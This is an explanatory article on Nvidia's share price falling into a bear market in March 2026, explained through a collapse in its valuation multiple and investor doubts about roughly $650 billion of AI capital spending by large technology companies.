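# Nvidia's bear market of March 2026 and the AI-led technology selloff

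## What happened to Nvidia's shares

Nvidia is an American company that designs the processors that run much of the world's artificial intelligence. In October 2025 it became the first public company to reach a market value of $5 trillion (Fortune, 2025). Five months later, on Monday 30 March 2026, its shares closed at $165.17. That was 20.2% below their record close, which put them in a bear market, the term investors use for a fall of 20% or more. Shares in other large technology companies were falling too. Investors doubted that four of those companies would earn a return on the roughly $650 billion they planned to spend on AI in 2026, and a war with Iran had pushed up oil prices and interest rates.

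The slump was short, and Nvidia closed at a record $208.26 on 24 April, according to GMT8 Press' *NVIDIA stock price closed at a record high* (2026). The shares fell again in the autumn, and by 20 November they had fallen for seven weeks in a row, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock clinches a stretch of weekly losses not seen since 2008* (2026).

A share is a slice of ownership in a company, and its price is what it last traded for. Multiplying the price by the number of shares gives the company's market value. Nvidia had about 24.3 billion shares at the start of 2026, so each $1 change in the share price changed its market value by about $24 billion. From the October record to the close of 30 March, the price fell by $41.87, which reduced Nvidia's market value by a little over $1 trillion.

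### What Nvidia sells, and who buys it

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. The company introduced it in 1999 to draw the images in video games, which requires many small calculations at once. Neural networks, the software behind modern AI, need much the same kind of arithmetic. In its annual report, NVIDIA (2026) dates the turning point to 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network trained on its chips, won an image-recognition contest. Data-center customers now typically buy far more than a single chip. One of Nvidia's liquid-cooled systems joins 72 of its Blackwell GPUs to 36 of its general-purpose processors. Nvidia also sells the switches and links that connect these systems, and it supplies CUDA, the software programmers use to run code on the chips.

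NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $215.9 billion for the fiscal year that ended on 25 January 2026, up 65% from the previous year. Data centers brought in $193.7 billion, about 90% of the total, and gaming brought in $16.0 billion. Net income was $120.1 billion, about 56% of revenue.

Users of Nvidia's systems include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, as well as Meta, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, and newer firms such as CoreWeave that rent out AI computing. Nvidia's revenue is harder to trace to any one of them. *Segment Information*, a note to Nvidia's accounts, distinguishes direct customers, which buy from Nvidia, from indirect customers, which get its products through a direct customer. A cloud company can be either, since it may order from Nvidia or buy finished servers from a manufacturer that has already bought the chips. In fiscal 2026, one direct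 customer accounted for 22% of revenue and another for 14%, but Nvidia named neither.

Investors had good reason to treat Nvidia's share price as a gauge of confidence in AI. Part of what the big technology companies spend on data centers becomes Nvidia's revenue (Fortune, 2026), and Nvidia has little other revenue. An investor who loses faith in AI and sells Alphabet also gives up a stake in its search-advertising business, so selling Nvidia is a much more direct bet against AI. Selling shares in OpenAI or Anthropic would have been more direct still, but neither company's shares were publicly traded in March 2026. Nvidia's shares are also very easy to trade. About 186 million shares, worth roughly $31 billion, changed hands on 30 March alone.

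The S&P 500, the best-known American share index, combines the share prices of about 500 large companies into a single number and gives the most valuable companies the most weight. Nvidia was the largest of them, so its share price had the most influence on the index. Choe (2025) reported in *Sinking Nvidia keeps Wall Street's gains in check* that on 11 November 2025 most stocks in the index were rising, but the index was up just 0.2% because Nvidia was falling.

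Nvidia's share price is a noisy gauge of investors' confidence in AI. It also responds to interest rates, American rules on selling chips to China, and efforts by Google, Amazon and other customers to design their own AI chips, so an investor could sell Nvidia over any of these and still believe fully in AI.

### The price from October to March

News reports use both closing and intraday prices, and mixing the two caused most of the confusion about how far Nvidia fell. The closing price, or close, is the official price at the end of the day's session in New York. Intraday prices are the other prices at which the shares trade during the session, and the highest and lowest are usually a few dollars above and below the close.

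The autumn daily prices in the table below come from Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* and Convex Trade's *Nvidia (NVDA) in 2025*, which give the same record close. The 2026 daily prices come from Stock Alarm. None of the prices needs adjusting for Nvidia's ten-for-one share split, which took place well before them, in June 2024, according to the company's investor pages. The dividend, at one cent a quarter, is too small to matter.

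| Date | What the price is | Price | Below record close | Below intraday high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 Oct 2025 | Intraday high | $212.19 | – | – |
| 29 Oct 2025 | Record close | $207.04 | – | 2.4% |
| 3 Nov 2025 | Highest close in November | $206.88 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Dec 2025 | Lowest close of the month | $170.94 | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| 5 Feb 2026 | Lowest close in February | $171.88 | 17.0% | 19.0% |
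| 27 Feb 2026 | Pre-war close | $177.19 | 14.4% | 16.5% |
| 25 Mar 2026 | Close | $178.68 | 13.7% | 15.8% |
| 26 Mar 2026 | Close | $171.24 | 17.3% | 19.3% |
| 27 Mar 2026 | Close | $167.52 | 19.1% | 21.1% |
| 30 Mar 2026 | Lowest close in March | $165.17 | 20.2% | 22.2% |
| 31 Mar 2026 | Close | $174.40 | 15.8% | 17.8% |

After the December low, the shares climbed back above $190 by late January, then fell 10% in the first four trading days of February. They rose 7.9% on 6 February, and by 25 February they stood at $195.56, which was 5.5% below the record.

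That evening Nvidia reported that revenue for the quarter to January had risen 73% from a year earlier. The shares fell 9.4% over the next two days, the second of which, Friday 27 February, was the last session before the attack on Iran. The shares were therefore already down when the war began, for reasons with no obvious connection to oil.

The timing of the losses suggests that the war did not cause the whole fall. On Monday 2 March, the first trading day after the attack, Nvidia rose 3.0%, and by 11 March it had reached $186.03, 5% above the pre-war close. The losses came later in the month. The shares dropped 3.3% on 20 March, recovered, and then fell for three sessions in a row, by 4.2% on Thursday 26 March, 2.2% on Friday and 1.4% on Monday, a total of 7.6%. On Tuesday 31 March they rose 5.6%.

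Nvidia's shares had fallen to about $171 in December and again in early February, and rebounded both times. Traders who study price charts call a level where buyers have tended to step in "support". On Friday 27 March the research firm Fundstrat wrote, in a note on the page *Nasdaq Composite Enters Correction Territory Due to 'Fog of War'*, that Nvidia had broken a floor dating back to September and might weaken to $165 before steadying. On Monday 30 March the shares closed at $165.17, their lowest close since July 2025. One accurate forecast is weak evidence that chart reading works, but the floor was visible in the prices.

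This was a mild bear market by Nvidia's standards. Between January and April 2025, the closing price fell 37%, from $149.43 to $94.31. Someone who bought at that April low was still up 75% at the close on 30 March 2026.

### The $166.21 figure and the 20% line

On 30 March, *The Mag 7 has Taken A Hit This Year* (Nate, 2026), an article for the newsletter Market Briefs, gave a different price for Nvidia of $166.21, down 21% from its November high, and described the stock as "squarely in bear market territory."

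The $166.21 figure is almost certainly a price from the middle of the 30 March session, when the shares traded between $164.27 and $169.45. In Stock Alarm's record, which runs from 20 January to 16 April, that is the only day whose range includes $166.21. No daily close matches the figure. The shares closed at $167.52 on the Friday before and at $165.17 on 30 March.

The 21% figure also needs to be corrected, or at least labelled as a fall from an intraday high. A price of $166.21 is 19.7% below November's highest close of $206.88, which is short of the 20% fall that usually defines a bear market. Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Corporation (LON:0R1I)*, a price history for Nvidia's shares as traded in London, lists a high of $211.32 on 3 November, and $166.21 is 21.3% below that. Both the record close and the record intraday high came earlier, on 29 October.

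MEXC's *Nvidia (NVDA) Trades Below S&P 500 Valuation* (2026), published the same day, reported a fall of "nearly 20%" from the October record of $207. This was correct as of Friday's close, the last before the session began, which was 19.1% below the record. The headline's figure of $800 billion for the loss of market value looks low. With 24.3 billion shares, the loss at Friday's close was about $960 billion.

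Whether Nvidia was in a bear market therefore depends on the ruler. The usual definitions are simple. A correction is a fall of at least 10% but less than 20% from a recent high, and a bear market is a fall of at least 20%. They leave open which high and which low to use. To find the line, take 80% of the starting price:

- From the record close, the line is 0.8 × $207.04 = $165.63. Nvidia closed below it on 30 March, for the first time, by 46 cents. The next day it closed almost $9 above.
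- From the intraday high, the line is 0.8 × $212.19 = $169.75. Nvidia opened at $170.00 on Friday 27 March, slipped past the line during the session and closed at $167.52, one trading day before it met the stricter test.

Even the second date is slightly uncertain. December's lowest close was only $1.19 above the $169.75 line, so the shares may have traded below it for part of a day that month. This uncertainty does not apply to closing prices.

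It is better to compare closing prices with closing prices, because a single hurried trade can set an intraday high, while the close comes from the busiest minutes of the day. On that measure, only one close put Nvidia in a bear market, by 46 cents. The 20% threshold is a convention, useful mainly for comparing one fall with another, and nothing about the company changes when its shares cross it. "About a fifth below the record" describes late March more accurately than either label.

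The phrase "bear market" had already appeared in headlines about Nvidia seven weeks earlier. MEXC's *NVIDIA stock sinks into a bear market* (2026), a repost of an article from the site crypto.news, is dated 6 February and describes a fall of "roughly 20%" from record highs. A summary by Whale Alert, *Nvidia plunges ~20% into bear market* (2026), is dated 5 February. The two are very probably the same report, because the summary's time of 20:30 UTC on 5 February matches the repost's time of 04:30 on 6 February in much of East Asia. That was 3:30 p.m. in New York, so the article came out before the trading session ended.

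The claim was premature on any measure. Nvidia's shares fell 19.4% from their intraday high in October to their lowest trade on 5 February, $171.03. Measured by closing prices, the fall was 17.0%. The 7.9% jump came the next day.

### The rest of the market

Indexes including the Nasdaq Composite and the Nasdaq 100 fell with Nvidia's shares in late March. The Composite covers nearly every company on the Nasdaq, the exchange where Nvidia trades, and the Nasdaq 100 covers the hundred largest outside finance. Technology companies dominate both indexes.

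The Nasdaq Composite entered a correction first, on Thursday 26 March, when it fell 2.4% to 21,408.08, more than 10% below its record, the Associated Press reported in *Wall Street falls to its worst drop since the Iran war* (2026). The AP dated that record to early 2026, but Axios, in *Stock indexes step into correction territory*, dated it to 29 October, the day of Nvidia's own record, and put the fall from it at 11%. Axios is probably right about the date, since the closely related Nasdaq 100 also peaked in October.

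The Nasdaq 100 then entered a correction on Friday 27 March, when it lost 1.9% to close at 23,132.77, more than 11% below its peak. *Nasdaq 100 Sinks Into Correction as Big Tech Keeps Falling* (Bloomberg, 2026) called it the index's first correction since President Trump's tariffs sent stocks plunging in April 2025. The selloff also extended beyond technology, and the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, had entered a correction the week before.

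The S&P 500, with its broader mix of industries, held up better. It closed at 6,477.16 on the Thursday, 7.2% below its record, and at 6,368.85 on the Friday, just under 9% below and short of a correction. Its losing run, which began before the war, had lasted five weeks and drew attention as the longest since the seven-week run that ended in May 2022.

Investors most closely watched the Magnificent Seven, the giant technology stocks that had led the market upward for several years: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. By 30 March all seven were at least 10% below their highs, according to Nate, with Microsoft down 34% and Meta 29%. Nvidia, the company most exposed to AI spending, had fallen much less than Microsoft and Meta, two of the companies doing that spending.

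Nate measured Nvidia's fall from an intraday high. If he measured the other six the same way, their percentage falls will look a point or two larger than they would between closing prices. Not all of the selling was about AI. Meta fell 8% on 26 March, the day after a jury found Instagram and YouTube liable in a trial over social-media addiction. Alphabet, which owns YouTube, fell 3.4% the same day and Amazon fell 2%, while Apple rose 0.1%.

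Nvidia's shares fell less than the broader market after the attack on Iran, which suggests that they did not lead the market down in March. They lost 5.5% from the pre-war close to Friday 27 March, while the S&P 500 lost 7.4%, by Fundstrat's figures. Tom Lee, the firm's head of research, pointed out that the Magnificent Seven as a group had also done better than the broader market since the attack. Nvidia's worst performance relative to other stocks came earlier. By the time the war started, its shares were already 14.4% below their record, even though the S&P 500 had set a record after Nvidia's peak.

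## How the price fell while expected profits rose

On 30 March 2026, Nvidia's shares closed a fifth below their October record, even though analysts had raised their forecasts of the company's earnings since then. The price fell because investors were paying less for each dollar of the coming year's expected earnings. They paid about $33 in October and a little over $19 by the end of March, the least since early 2019.

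These figures are Nvidia's forward price-to-earnings ratio (forward P/E), which investors often call the multiple. It is the share price divided by expected earnings per share over the next 12 months. Earnings per share is profit divided by the number of shares, and the expected figure is usually the consensus, an average of forecasts by analysts who follow the company.

### Splitting the fall in two

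Rearranging the definition gives an identity, an equation that is always true:

price = forward P/E × expected earnings per share

A change in the price must therefore come from a change in the multiple, a change in expected earnings, or both. Percentage changes in the two do not add up neatly, because the two numbers multiply. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

ln(P₁/P₀) = ln(M₁/M₀) + ln(E₁/E₀)

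Here P is the price, M the multiple and E expected earnings per share, with 0 marking the start and 1 the end.

Nvidia's share price was $207.04 at its record close and $165.17 on 30 March. Price-to-earnings multiples are harder to compare because data firms survey different analysts and do not all define earnings in the same way, so it is safest to take both multiples from one firm. LSEG, the data company that owns the London Stock Exchange, has figures near both dates.

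*Nvidia’s PE sinks to seven-year low as war and AI angst weigh* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026), a Reuters report using LSEG data, put Nvidia's share price in March at 19.6 times expected earnings. That was at Friday's close of $167.52, so expected earnings were about $8.55 a share. At Monday's lower close the multiple works out to 19.3, which agrees with the "just over 19" in another Reuters report, *US tech stocks struggle for safe haven appeal in Iran market fallout* (Krauskopf, 2026).

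The October multiple has to be estimated from a November one. On 18 November, LSEG analyst Dhillon (2025) put Nvidia's forward P/E at 30.7 and its market value at $4.7 trillion in *StarMine Spotlight (#002): StarMine Flags Strong Analyst Sentiment Ahead of Nvidia Earnings*. With 24.3 billion shares, that implies a price of about $193 and expected earnings of about $6.30 per share. Dividing the record close by $6.30 gives a multiple of 32.9. The true October figure was probably slightly higher, because analysts raised their forecasts in the three weeks between the two dates.

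Putting these numbers into the equation gives:

−0.226 = −0.531 + 0.305

In ordinary percentages, the multiple fell 41%, expected earnings rose 36%, and the price fell 20%. If the multiple had stayed at 32.9, the higher forecasts would have raised the share price to about $281. The lower multiple alone, with forecasts unchanged at $6.30 a share, would have cut it to about $122.

Figures from other sources differ slightly. On the day of the record, Vlastelica and Patnaik (2025), in *Nvidia becomes first US$5 tril firm as AI rally picks up steam*, reported a multiple of "less than 34", against a five-year average of about 39. Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA's Valuation Hits Seven-Year Low* (2026) gave 19.9 for 30 March, using data from the service Koyfin. David Royal, chief investment officer at the fund manager Thrivent, used rounder numbers, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI trade is over*, described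 a fall from the low 30s to around 20.

| October multiple | March multiple | Change in multiple | Change in expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32.9 (LSEG) | 19.3 (LSEG) | −41% | +36% |
| 34 (Bloomberg's upper limit) | 19.3 (LSEG) | −43% | +40% |
| 32.9 (LSEG) | 19.9 (Koyfin) | −39% | +32% |
| 32 (Royal, roughly) | 20 (Royal, roughly) | −38% | +28% |

In every row, the multiple fell by nearly twice as much as the price, or more. How much expected earnings rose is less certain, and mixing sources changes the figure by up to 12 percentage points.

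### How much of the rise in forecasts was real

Part of the 36% rise in expected earnings came from the passage of time rather than from higher forecasts. A forward P/E uses expected earnings for the next 12 months, so the period it covers moves with the calendar. In late October that period included the last quarter of fiscal 2026, and by late March it ran into the spring of 2027. Nvidia's profits were growing fast, so this five-month shift would have raised expected earnings even if no analyst had changed a forecast.

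Forecasts for one fixed year avoid this problem. The investment research firm Zacks put the consensus forecast for revenue in fiscal 2027 (the year to January 2027) at $275 billion before Nvidia's November report, $293 billion after it, and nearly $315 billion shortly before the February results, a rise of about 15%. After those results, the consensus for that year's earnings per share rose about 5.5%. Together the upgrades come to about 21%, so the calendar accounts for the remaining rise of about 12%.

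The split is rough because it uses revenue as a stand-in for earnings and combines figures from different surveys. It may also understate the upgrades. Wallstreetcn reported that analysts expected Nvidia's revenue to grow 71% in fiscal 2027, which implies about $369 billion. That is 34% more than the original $275 billion, and on that figure nearly all of the increase in expected earnings would come from upgrades.

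The passage of time also explains a little of the fall in the multiple. If investors' views of Nvidia had not changed between October and March, and the shares had earned a normal return of 10% a year, the price would have risen about 4% and expected earnings about 12%, so the multiple would have fallen about 7%. It actually fell 41%, so most of the fall had another cause.

A change in Nvidia's accounting has the opposite effect. Analysts usually forecast the adjusted, or "non-GAAP", profit that companies often publish beside the one American accounting rules require. Until January 2026, Nvidia's adjusted profit left out the cost of paying employees in shares. From fiscal 2027 Nvidia includes that cost, which it expected to be about $1.9 billion in the first quarter. If analysts had switched to the new definition, this lowers expected earnings by roughly 3%. On the old definition the March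 multiple would have been about 18.7, so on a like-for-like basis the multiple fell slightly more than the table shows.

### The February results

The same thing happened within days when Nvidia reported results on 25 February. Revenue for the quarter to 25 January was $68.1 billion, up 20% from the previous quarter. Analysts had expected $66.2 billion, according to S&P Global's *Nvidia post earnings review* (2026). Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of making the products, was 75.0%, two percentage points higher than a year before.

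Profit also beat expectations. Adjusted earnings were $1.62 a share, about 5% above the $1.54 consensus in Newsquawk's *EARNINGS PRIMER* (2026). S&P Global reported a beat of 18.4%, but it used unadjusted earnings of $1.76 a share, which included $5.5 billion of gains on Nvidia's investments in other companies, so the adjusted figure is the better guide to how the chip business was doing.

Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter was better still. The company expected revenue of $78.0 billion, plus or minus 2%, assuming no sales of AI processors to Chinese data centers. The average analyst estimate was $72.60 billion, according to Reuters' *Nvidia shares fall as upbeat forecasts fail to excite investors* (2026).

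The shares fell 5.5% the next day. Reuters attributed the fall to growing concern about the returns on AI spending, and Semafor's *Nvidia stock falls despite strong earnings* (2026) attributed it to doubts that the spending could last. Both explanations were published the same day, and it is hard to know how much weight to give them. The shares had closed at a three-month high just before the results, so investors may already have been counting on good news.

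Analysts raised their forecasts. Newsquawk's consensus for fiscal 2027 earnings was $7.82 a share before the results. Analytics Insight's *Investor Outlook* later put it at $8.25, 73% more than Nvidia earned in fiscal 2026. The price fell 9.4% between the close before the results and the pre-war close two days later. It went from 25.0 times the earlier forecast to 21.5 times the later one, a 14% fall in the multiple. Both forecasts are for the same fiscal year, so none of this fall came from switching to a later year's earnings.

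### The rest of the technology sector

Fast-growing companies normally have higher multiples than slow-growing ones because investors are also paying for larger future profits. By late March Nvidia had lost that premium, and its multiple was almost the same as the S&P 500's. Yet analysts expected Nvidia's earnings to grow more than 70% in its current fiscal year, compared with 19% in 2026 for the S&P 500, BNN Bloomberg reported.

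Several headlines called Nvidia cheaper than the S&P 500. FactSet's data supports this, with an earnings multiple of 19.7 for Nvidia and 20.3 for the index. MEXC's *Nvidia (NVDA) Stock Is Now Cheaper Than the S&P 500* (2026) called this the first such discount in 13 years. LSEG's data is less clear. BNN Bloomberg gave 19.6 for Nvidia and about 20 for the index, but Krauskopf gave 19.3 for the index at Friday's close. The gap is too small to settle which was cheaper.

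The forward P/E of the S&P 500's technology sector also fell, from 32 in late October to 20 on 27 March, according to Krauskopf, even though analysts expected the sector's earnings to grow 43% in 2026. That was below the sector's ten-year average, which Ranasinghe had reported for Reuters as 22.2 in November 2025. The multiple for the S&P 500 as a whole fell less. In early April, Michael Wilson of Morgan Stanley put it at 18% below its six-month peak, Lichtenberg reported.

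Microsoft's forward P/E fell from 35 in August 2025 to about 20, and Alphabet's fell from almost 30 in January to 24. Microsoft is the more useful comparison because its multiple fell 43%, about as much as Nvidia's. Its share price was down 34% from its high, while Nvidia's was down about 20%. Nvidia's shares fell less largely because its expected earnings had risen much faster, by about 36% compared with roughly 15% at Microsoft.

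### What a low multiple can mean

In standard valuation theory, a share is worth all the profits that its owners will eventually receive, with later profits counting for less. The discount rate, the yearly return that investors require, determines how much less. If a company pays out all its profit, and the profit grows at a constant rate for ever, the sum reduces to a short formula:

forward P/E = 1 / (r − g)

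Here r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate. No company can grow 70% a year forever, so for Nvidia g represents a period of fast growth followed by slow growth. The formula is crude, but it shows how sensitive a multiple is to the gap between r and g. A multiple of 32.9 implies a gap of 3.0 percentage points, and a multiple of 19.3 implies a gap of 5.2. An increase of just over two points in the gap is therefore enough to produce the whole fall in the multiple.

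A higher discount rate could explain the fall in Nvidia's multiple. If investors expected long-run growth of 7%, the multiple would fall from 32.9 to 19.3 when their required return rose from 10% to about 12%. The war had pushed up interest rates, which tends to raise the return that investors require on shares. But a two-point rise across the whole market would also have cut Apple's multiple, from 30 to about 18. *Nvidia's hyper-growth keeps stock valuation out of bubble zone* (Vlastelica, Reinicke and Patnaik, 2025) put the multiples in late August 2025 at 30 for Apple, 32 for Microsoft and just under 33 for Nvidia. On 30 March Apple's was still 28.7, according to Koyfin, while the other two had fallen to about 20. If the discount rate was the main cause, investors must have raised it mostly for companies tied to AI.

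Slower growth in later years would have had the same effect. With a required return of 10%, a fall in long-run growth from 7% to a little under 5% would have been enough. This is compatible with analysts' rising forecasts, which were mostly about the next year or two. Expected earnings for the next 12 months were only about 5% of the share price in March, and the other 95% depended on what came afterwards. Chip companies have often gone from boom to bust, and Vlastelica and colleagues noted that the main index of semiconductor shares had fallen more than 45% twice in two decades as demand slumped. Paul Meeks of the investment firm Freedom Capital Markets told them the worry was going "from explosive growth to nothing" once everyone had built their data centers. The trader Dennis Dick told Reuters in March 2026 that new technology could displace Nvidia's chips within two or three years.

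Investors may also have disbelieved the forecasts. Published multiples use analysts' estimates, so a shareholder who privately expects lower earnings is paying a higher multiple than the published one. Analysts themselves disagreed. Shortly before the February results, Nvidia's shares traded at 19 times the highest forecast of fiscal 2027 earnings and 29 times the lowest, according to *Nvidia earnings preview* (Otto, 2026), so the highest forecast was about 50% above the lowest.

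Disbelief in the earnings forecasts is a weak explanation for the whole fall, however. If investors were still paying 32.9 times the earnings they privately expected, then at $165.17 they expected only $5.02 a share, barely more than the $4.77 Nvidia had just earned. But Nvidia's guidance for the next quarter pointed to about $1.70 a share, or nearly $7 a year with no further growth. To expect only $5.02, investors would have had to believe that profits would start shrinking almost at once.

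The multiple doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it is the price divided by the forecast. A 12% required return with 7% growth gives nearly the same multiple as a 10% return with 5% growth, and smaller changes in all three factors could easily have combined. If investors expected profits 10% below the forecasts, the gap between the required return and growth had to widen by only 1.6 percentage points instead of 2.1.

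Later results gave investors less reason to doubt the profit forecasts. Kyal (2026) reports in *Nvidia postQ* that Nvidia's revenue rose 106% from a year earlier in the quarter to July 2026, and that the company then forecast growth of about 70% for fiscal 2028, where analysts had expected 44%. But strong profits did not restore the old multiple. In early July it was 18, even lower than in March, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). That is consistent with a lasting worry about the years after the boom, but the same report gave a more ordinary reason, which was that investors were selling Nvidia to buy other chipmakers, especially memory makers.

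## Why $650 billion of AI spending worried investors

Investors who worried about Nvidia's later years were mostly worried about its customers. In late January and early February 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta announced their planned capital expenditure (capex) for the year, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers, chips and servers. With an estimate for Microsoft, the total came to about $650 billion. All four were highly profitable and could easily afford to start, but investors doubted that the equipment would earn back its cost before it went out of date.

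### Adding up the $650 billion

Three of the four numbers are the companies' own forecasts. Meta (2026) forecast capital expenditure of $115 billion to $135 billion on 28 January. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) gave a range of $175 billion to $185 billion on 4 February, and Amazon (2026) said on 5 February that it expected to invest about $200 billion.

Microsoft gave no forecast for calendar 2026, so outsiders had to estimate its spending. GeekWire reported that the company's capital spending was $34.9 billion from July to September 2025, and Microsoft put the next quarter's at $37.5 billion. Doubling the sum of those two quarters gives about $145 billion a year. This estimate is the least certain part of the total, because Microsoft expected its spending to dip in the quarter after that.

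The low ends add up to $635 billion and the high ends to $665 billion, with a midpoint of $650 billion. Fortune counted more than $630 billion in February, and *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the early plans at $640 billion or more.

| Company | Capex in 2025 | Plan for 2026 | Increase at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $131.8bn | about $200bn | 52% |
| Alphabet | $91.4bn | $175–185bn | 97% |
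| Meta | $72.2bn | $115–135bn | 73% |
| Microsoft | about $120bn | about $145bn (run rate) | about 20% |
| Total | about $415bn | $635–665bn | about 56% |

Microsoft's 2025 figure in the table is also an estimate. It combines the $96.6 billion the company spent from April to December with an assumed amount for January to March, slightly less than the $24.2 billion it spent from April to June.

The midpoint of Alphabet's planned range for 2026 capital spending was at least 50% higher than analysts had expected. Their estimates were about $115 billion on LSEG's figures and $119.5 billion on Bloomberg's, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet’s 2026 capex forecast soars* (2026).

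The $650 billion is only a rough measure of spending on AI. It includes some spending on other things, such as the robots and satellites in Amazon's plan. But it excludes Oracle, CoreWeave and every other company building data centers, as well as a good deal of rent. Accountants treat a lease that covers most of a building's life as a purchase (a finance lease) and a shorter one as rent (an operating lease). Operating leases never appear in capex, and the four companies count finance leases differently. Microsoft includes them in capex, and they came to $6.7 billion in the December quarter. Meta includes only the principal it repays each year, and Amazon's 2025 figure covers only cash purchases. These definitions can change the total by tens of billions of dollars. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) reported that in July FactSet put 2026 spending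 near $800 billion by including finance leases and customer prepayments. At the time, the companies' own plans totaled between $720 billion and $745 billion.

Investors had tolerated rising capex for years. According to Fortune (2026), the spending had supported record valuations when investors thought it was warranted, but companies "get punished" when investors worry about the returns. Microsoft's shares fell nearly 5% in after-hours trading on 28 January (Fortune, 2026), and Amazon's fell more than 8% after its own announcement, according to FreightWaves' *Amazon posts Q4 gains from fulfillment orders and faster last-mile delivery*. Some of the companies' results were also disappointing, as growth at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, had slowed from 40% to 39%, and Amazon's earnings were slightly below forecasts. But on Microsoft's call, Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley said the core issue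 was the return on capex, noting that the shares were down even though earnings had grown 24%.

### From cash to profit

Suppose a company pays $6 billion for servers that it expects to use for six years. Its cash falls by $6 billion when it pays the supplier, but its profit falls by only $1 billion that year. Accounting rules spread the cost over the servers' useful life through a yearly charge called depreciation. The charges continue for five more years, even if the company never buys another server.

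Alphabet spent $91.4 billion on capex in 2025, but its depreciation was only $21.1 billion, up 38% from 2024. It had yet to deduct most of the cost of its new data centers from its profits. Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, warned that depreciation would grow faster in the first quarter of 2026 and "meaningfully increase" over the year. Meta had a similar gap, with capex of $72.2 billion and depreciation and amortization of $18.6 billion.

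The cost shows up much sooner in free cash flow, which is the cash a company's operations bring in minus capex. Companies use it to buy back shares, pay dividends and repay debt. Amazon's operations brought in $139.5 billion in 2025, 20% more than the year before, but its free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion to $11.2 billion because it spent so much more on equipment. Meta's free cash flow fell from $52.1 billion to $43.6 billion, while Alphabet still had $73.3 billion.

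The table below shows how the new plans would affect these figures, based on information available in February. It subtracts the midpoint of each company's planned capex from its 2025 operating cash flow. The last column shows how much each company's operating cash flow had to grow to keep free cash flow at zero.

| Company | Operating cash flow, 2025 | Free cash flow, 2025 | Free cash flow in 2026 with no growth in operating cash | Growth needed to break even |
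|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $139.5bn | $11.2bn | −$60.5bn | 43% |
| Alphabet | $164.7bn | $73.3bn | −$15.3bn | 9% |
| Meta | $115.8bn | $43.6bn | −$9.2bn | 8% |

Alphabet and Meta had a good chance of keeping their free cash flow positive, since their revenues had grown 15% and 22% in 2025. Amazon had almost no chance, because another year of 20% growth in operating cash flow would have left it about $33 billion short of covering its planned capital spending.

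A company with negative free cash flow has to run down its savings, borrow or sell shares. All three had plenty of savings but had begun to borrow anyway. At the end of 2025, Alphabet held $126.8 billion in cash and marketable securities, and Meta held $81.6 billion. Meta raised $29.9 billion of long-term debt in the last quarter of 2025, which doubled its total to $58.7 billion, and bought back no shares. Amazon raised $14.9 billion in the same quarter. Alphabet issued $24.8 billion of notes in November and later sold another $20 billion of bonds, which drew more than $100 billion of orders, according to Rivkin's *Alphabet Inc (GOOG:NASDAQ)*.

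Those orders are good evidence that lenders, who need only to be repaid with interest, did not fear a default. Shareholders were concerned because they own whatever is left over, and less was left over each quarter. Microsoft had free cash flow of $5.9 billion in the December quarter but paid out $12.7 billion in dividends and share buybacks. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, described the shareholders' complaint to Fortune as "you're taking all your cash and all your cash flow and investing it."

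### How long AI chips stay useful

Depreciation depends on how long a company expects its equipment to stay useful. Microsoft spreads the cost of its servers over six years, and Alphabet generally does the same. If AI chips become uneconomic after three years, the companies are reporting too much profit now and will have to report less later.

About two thirds of Microsoft's capex went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, and about 60% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers. If two thirds of the $650 billion went on similar equipment, that equipment would cost about $433 billion. The yearly depreciation charge would be $72 billion if the cost were spread over six years and $144 billion if it were spread over three. The $72 billion difference is nearly as large as Amazon's 2025 operating income of $80 billion.

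A chip can stop being worth running long before it breaks. Newer chips do more calculations for the same electricity, and cloud companies were short of power and finished buildings. In a full data center, each old chip takes up space and power that a better one could use. But while customers want more computing than the companies can supply, even old chips get used.

Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, asked on Microsoft's January call how investors could be sure that customers would still pay for the company's servers in years four, five and six. Microsoft depreciated the servers over six years, but the contracts in its backlog averaged only two and a half years.

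Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, replied that the average was misleading because it included many short contracts for office software, while Azure contracts ran longer. She said customers had already signed contracts covering most of the useful life of many of the GPUs, and that contracts with some of the largest customers covered the chips' entire lives. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, added that Microsoft used software to run even the latest models on its older machines.

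Hood's answer is strong if customers can keep paying. A customer that has agreed to pay for a chip for six years bears the risk that a better one comes out in year three. But Microsoft's largest AI customer was OpenAI, a young company whose commitments to Microsoft alone ran to hundreds of billions of dollars.

Changing the assumed life of a chip changes the depreciation a company reports, but not the cash it has already spent. The chip's actual life affects future spending, because a company whose chips last three years has to buy twice as many over six years as one whose chips last six.

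### How much revenue the spending needs

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much the new equipment has to bring in:

yearly revenue needed = (capex ÷ useful life + required return × capex) ÷ margin before depreciation

The first term recovers the cost of the equipment over its life. The second gives investors a return on their capital. The margin is the share of revenue left after running costs such as electricity and staff, but before depreciation, which the first term already covers.

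If the assets last five years, recovering the $650 billion cost takes $130 billion a year. A required return of 10% adds $65 billion a year, for a total of $195 billion. At a margin of 60%, that would take $325 billion of revenue a year.

The 60% is a reasonable assumption. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an operating margin of 35% after depreciation in the last quarter of 2025, so its margin before depreciation was well above that. The table shows how the answer changes with each assumption.

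| Assumptions | Yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|
| Five years, 10% return, 60% margin | $325bn |
| Useful life of three years | $469bn |
| Useful life of six years | $289bn |
| Required return of 8% | $303bn |
| Required return of 12% | $347bn |
| Margin of 50% | $390bn |
| Margin of 70% | $279bn |
| Six years, 8% return, 70% margin | $229bn |
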